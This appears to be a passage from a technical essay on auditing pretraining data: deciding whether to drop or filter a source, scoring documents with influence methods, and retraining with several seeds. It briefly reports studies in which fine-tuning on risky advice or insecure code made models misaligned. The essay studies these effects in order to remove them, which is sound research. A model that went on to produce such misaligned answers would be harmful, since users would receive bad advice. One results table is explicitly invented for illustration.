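| How does the data shape the model's computation? | A separately tested account of what happens inside the network | Which curation policy is best |

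An auditor doesn't have to work through the rows in order. Developers who want to drop a forum need evidence only for the fourth row, and they can get it without knowing which posts caused the harm. If they want to write a filter and apply it to other forums, they also need evidence for the third row, because the filter works only if a pattern holds in text the auditor hasn't scored.

Matlin and colleagues concede that developers may be able to decide without attribution. They could try a few removals directly, or select text with a classifier or by its perplexity. Earlier results are mixed. A language-model judge chose better deletions than EK-FAC in Rosser and Lee's positive control (the mixture with risky financial advice), but EK-FAC did better than a harmfulness classifier on bad career advice.

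A fair comparison has to include the compute used to calculate influence scores. Matlin and colleagues propose letting the method that needs less compute use the difference for more training text or more trial mixtures, and repeating each pretraining run at least three times. They accept that their case for attribution fails if attribution can't outperform the other method under these conditions. They did not run this comparison. They expect attribution to be worth the extra compute when opposing effects cancel within a broad group, or when rival explanations call for different filters.

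### Dropping a source or filtering it

Suppose that a share p of a source's documents is harmful. A filter deletes a share r of the harmful documents (its recall) and a share f of the benign ones (its false-positive rate). Each harmful document does an amount of harm h, and each benign one has a value v on the same scale. As a share of the original source, the filter leaves (1 − r)p harmful documents and (1 − f)(1 − p) benign ones. Dropping the whole source would also remove those harmful documents, at the cost of the benign ones, so it is better than filtering when

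(1 − r)·p·h > (1 − f)·(1 − p)·v

By the same reasoning, filtering is better than leaving the source alone when r·p·h > f·(1 − p)·v.

Choosing which documents to delete is like choosing which patients to treat. A doctor can treat every patient, none, or only those whom a test identifies. *Decision curve analysis revisited* (Rousson and Zumbrunn, 2011) compares these options by weighing the benefit of treating a sick patient against the loss from treating a healthy one.

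The positive control supplies values for r and f. Half of its 12,000 documents were harmful, so p is 0.5 if the auditor treats the whole mixture as one source.

| Method | Harmful documents left | Benign documents left | Filter if h/v is above | Drop everything if h/v is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 2,981 | 3,019 | 0.99 | 1.01 |
| EK-FAC | 1,751 | 4,249 | 0.41 | 2.4 |
| Probe | 1,417 | 4,583 | 0.31 | 3.2 |
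| Language-model judge | 163 | 5,837 | 0.03 | 36 |

The last column is the number of benign documents left for each harmful one. With EK-FAC, developers should drop the whole mixture if the harm from one harmful document is more than about 2.4 times the value of one benign document. With the judge, the threshold is about 36 times. Random deletion is almost never the best choice, because it removes harmful and benign documents at the same rate.

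The break-even point also depends heavily on p. If only 2% of a source were harmful and EK-FAC had the same r and f, developers should drop the source only if h were more than about 119 times v. If h were less than about 20 times v, they should keep the whole source, because the filter would delete too many benign documents for each harmful one.

The ratio h/v also determines how strict the filter should be. Developers should delete a document if its probability of being harmful is above v/(h + v), which is 10% when h is nine times v. A cut-off chosen for accuracy may be far from v/(h + v). In data on deaths from heart disease, Rousson and Zumbrunn found that the cut-off with the best balance of detections and false alarms was about 31%. Using that cut-off was worse than treating everyone or treating no one for patients or doctors whose own threshold was much higher or lower.

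Estimating v requires knowing what would replace the deleted text. The ordinary conversations in the positive control came from a much larger public collection, so developers could replace them easily. The loss from deleting one would be close to zero, and dropping the mixture would be the obvious choice even if a good filter were available. Deleting text from a rare collection of medical dialogues could lose more, because it might have no substitute.

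The rule assumes that the effects of documents add up, and the positive control shows that this can be badly wrong. If every financial example contributed equally to the original misalignment rate of 18.72%, the 1,751 left after filtering with EK-FAC would produce a rate of about 5.5%, but the measured rate was 12.15%. The 163 left after filtering with the judge would produce about 0.5%, but none of the 800 test answers was misaligned. For a large enough h, developers following the rule would drop the mixture even after using the judge, although there was no measured misalignment left to remove. The rule is therefore a way to choose what to try first. Once developers have retrained on the filtered data, they should replace the rule's left-hand side with the harm they measure.

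### Reading and scoring a sample

An auditor usually doesn't know p, r or f in advance, or whether document scores are accurate enough to use. The steps below start with the one that needs the fewest resources, and the auditor can stop once the decision is clear. Researchers have used most of these steps separately, but the full sequence is untested. A condition here means one version of the training data, and a seed sets the random choices in a training run, such as the order of the documents.

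| Step | Error it can reveal | Cost for a corpus of 24 sources |
|---|---|---|
| Read 300 random documents from each source | An unexpected type of document inside a source | 7,200 documents to read |
| Compare scores within and between sources | A source score that describes few of the source's documents | 7,200 documents to score |
| Retrain without the top-scored half, the bottom-scored half and a random half of a suspect source | Document scores that don't predict the effect of deletion | Three extra conditions per suspect source |
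| Repeat each condition with several seeds | A difference caused by chance | Multiplies the cost of all retraining |
| Remove suspect pairs of sources together | Redundant or complementary sources | One extra condition per pair |
| Regroup the documents and repeat | A result that depends on where the auditor drew the boundaries | Almost nothing for document scores, but new training runs for leave-group-out effects |

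If a type of document makes up a share s of a source, a random sample of n documents misses it with probability (1 − s)ⁿ. For s = 1%, this falls below 5% at n = 299, which is where the figure of 300 comes from. *Statistical design considerations for pilot studies transitioning therapies* uses the same formula for side effects in small medical trials. If none of n patients has the side effect, its true rate is below 1 − 0.05^(1/n) with 95% confidence. An auditor would have to read about 3,000 documents for a 95% chance of finding a type that makes up 0.1% of a source.

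Finding a harmful type of document is easier than measuring how common it is. If 3 of 300 sampled documents are harmful, the true share could plausibly be from about 0.2% to 2.9%. Over that range, the break-even value of h/v changes by a factor of about 14, so the auditor would need a larger sample before relying on the drop-or-filter rule. Reading the documents also can't identify those that contribute to harm without looking harmful.

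The auditor can then score the same 7,200 documents and calculate how much of the variance in scores is between sources. If that share is low, the auditor should look inside the sources, including those with scores near zero, where strong opposing effects may cancel out. Choi and colleagues split random groups of handwritten digits into two clusters each. In one group, the clusters had opposite effects on several of the ten digits.

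Choi and colleagues also found that variation in the influence scores for the chosen behaviour predicted the error of a summed score better than variation in the gradients as a whole. An auditor should therefore measure how much a source's documents differ in their scores for the harm. A source may cover many subjects, but its documents may still affect that harm similarly.

Scoring a sample takes fairly little compute. Rosser and Lee scored 25,000 documents with EK-FAC in about two hours on eight high-end graphics processors. Most of the compute went to approximating the Hessian, and an auditor can reuse that approximation to score the same data for other behaviours.

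### Splitting a suspect source

A low between-source share may reflect real differences within sources or error in the scores. To find out which, the auditor can retrain the model in separate runs without the top-scored half of a suspect source, without the bottom-scored half, and without a random half. Each half should contain the same number of tokens, and the auditor should replace the removed text with the same kind of text in every run so that all runs are equally long. Here is an invented set of results.

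| Training data | Harmful answers |
|---|---|
| With the whole source | 12% |
| Without the top-scored half | 7% |
| Without a random half | 9% |
| Without the bottom-scored half | 11% |
| Without the source | 4% |

The scores are useful here because deleting the top half lowers the rate by 5 points, compared with 3 for a random half and 1 for the bottom half. The auditor could split the top half again to see whether a smaller deletion would be enough. Paulo and colleagues ran a similar test with fifths of their bad-advice datasets. Deleting halves usually produces larger effects, which are easier to distinguish from chance, but it shows less precisely where the harm is concentrated.

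If all three deletions had similar effects, the documents might contribute equally or the scores might be wrong. Either way, developers would have no useful ranking and would have to keep or drop the whole source unless another filter worked better. If removing any half had no effect but removing the whole source did, the remaining half would be enough to teach the behaviour.

### How many times to retrain

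One run per condition can give the wrong answer. In *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, Schreiber and Goldstein (2026) fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code with two seeds each. With both seeds, two models became significantly more misaligned than versions trained on secure code. Three others did so with only one seed. An auditor who had trained one of those three models once could have cleared the dataset or blamed it, depending on the seed. *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025) reports an extreme case in which a small Llama model scored 0.73 for harmfulness with one seed and 0.82 with another after the same fine-tuning.

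The number of runs an auditor needs depends on the size of the effect. Suppose the rate of harmful answers varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 2 percentage points. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 5-point difference between two conditions at the 5% significance level, the auditor needs about four runs of each condition. Detecting a 2-point difference takes about 16 or 17 runs of each.

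Random variation can also make a good attribution method look bad. Researchers often test a method by retraining on many random subsets of the data and correlating the predicted results with the measured ones. Vary, Mousavi-Hosseini and Grosse (2026), in *Efficient and Accurate Causal Validation of Training Data Attribution*, show that the expected correlation is roughly

true correlation / √(1 + λ/R)

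where R is the number of runs per subset and λ is the variance between seeds divided by the variance caused by changing the data. They estimated λ at 0.19 and 0.39 for two language models and 3.43 for an image classifier. With λ = 3.43, a method with a true correlation of 0.5 would appear to have one of 0.24 with a single run per subset, and 0.39 with five.

Vary and colleagues estimate the noise from two runs per subset and correct for it. They got the same result as the usual five-run test, at the same accuracy, with two to five times fewer retrainings. The correction helps an auditor judge an attribution method over many subsets, but it doesn't make the measured effect of removing one source more precise.

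Checking the scores of single documents this way takes far more compute. *LoRIF* (2026) describes 2,550 training runs of a small GPT-2 model to measure the effects of removing 50 sequences, one at a time, from a training set of only 1,024. *Distributional Training Data Attribution* (2025) reports that, for a small network trained on data about concrete, the correlation between predicted and measured effects of single removals came near 90% only with hundreds of seeds. Removing half a source should have a much larger effect than removing one document, so an auditor can test it with far fewer runs.

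### Pairs of sources and other groupings

The auditor should next remove suspect sources in pairs, using the two-by-two design described earlier. Retraining for every pair would be too expensive, but the interaction term from Heo and colleagues could help choose which pairs to test. In their notation, the estimated interaction between removing source A and removing source B is

(1/N²) u_Aᵀ H_f u_B

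With u already computed for each source, this takes little extra work. Heo and colleagues tested the term on groups of examples, and no one seems to have used it to screen pairs of sources. The term also describes only small changes around the finished model, so it could miss cases like the archaic bird names. The auditor should still test pairs that share a task or a template.

The last step is to group the documents differently, for instance by genre instead of website. New training runs are worth paying for only if the new grouping would change what the developers delete.

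### Aggregation error and estimator error

If a prediction fails, the auditor needs to know why, because the possible causes have different remedies. One possible cause is aggregation error, which comes from using a group's score to describe its members. To detect it, the auditor changes the unit but keeps the same estimator. In the earlier example, a regression across forums gave a mean score of 0.65 for flagged posts. Suppose the auditor scores the flagged posts in one forum with the same method and gets a mean of 0.2. Apart from sampling error, the 0.45 gap is the aggregation error for that forum, and scoring individual posts removes it.

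The figure of 0.2 could still be wrong. Estimator error is the difference between a unit's score and the true effect of the change it is supposed to estimate. To detect this error, the auditor keeps the unit the same and compares the score with the effect measured by retraining. Comparing two estimators is a weaker test. As Li and colleagues note, if two methods estimate the same quantity and disagree, at least one must be wrong, but the disagreement doesn't show which.

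Deng and colleagues measured estimator error with no aggregation involved, because they scored and tested single examples. They traced the error to three causes:

- The formula may not match the real training procedure, as in the AdamW mismatch described earlier.
- The formula approximates a curved response with a straight line. This error grows with the learning rate, which sets the size of each update, and with the number of updates that follow.
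- Rounding and other hardware effects add a small error that no attribution method can remove.

The second cause can be serious even after correcting for the optimiser. For a one-billion-parameter Llama model, the rank correlation between corrected scores and true effects was 0.67 at the lowest learning rate and 0.28 at the highest. Deng and colleagues also derived an estimate of the size of each example's error that doesn't require retraining. For small image networks, this estimate had a rank correlation of 0.83 to 0.89 with the true error, but they did not validate it on language models. An auditor working on a language model would still need to retrain, and Matlin and colleagues suggest retraining small models before rejecting an explanation of the harm.

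When the auditor retrains without a whole group, the result also includes interactions, which the summed scores leave out. The random half in the split-source test helps to measure them. If documents interact only in pairs, a random half contains about a quarter of the pairs, so interactions contribute a quarter as much to its effect. The interaction part of the whole source's effect is then

2 × (2 × rate without a random half − rate with the source − rate without the source)

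For the invented results above, this is 2 × (18 − 12 − 4) = 4 points. Removing the source lowers the rate by 8 points, so the separate effects of its documents account for the other 4. If the influence scores, converted to the same scale, predicted a fall of 4 points, the estimator would be right about the separate effects, and interactions would explain the whole shortfall. If they predicted a fall of 2 points, estimator error would account for 2 of the 6 missing points and interactions for the other 4.

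This calculation magnifies random variation. With a standard deviation of 2 points between seeds and 12 runs per condition, the estimated interaction has a standard error of about 2.8 points, so an interaction of 4 points could easily be due to chance.
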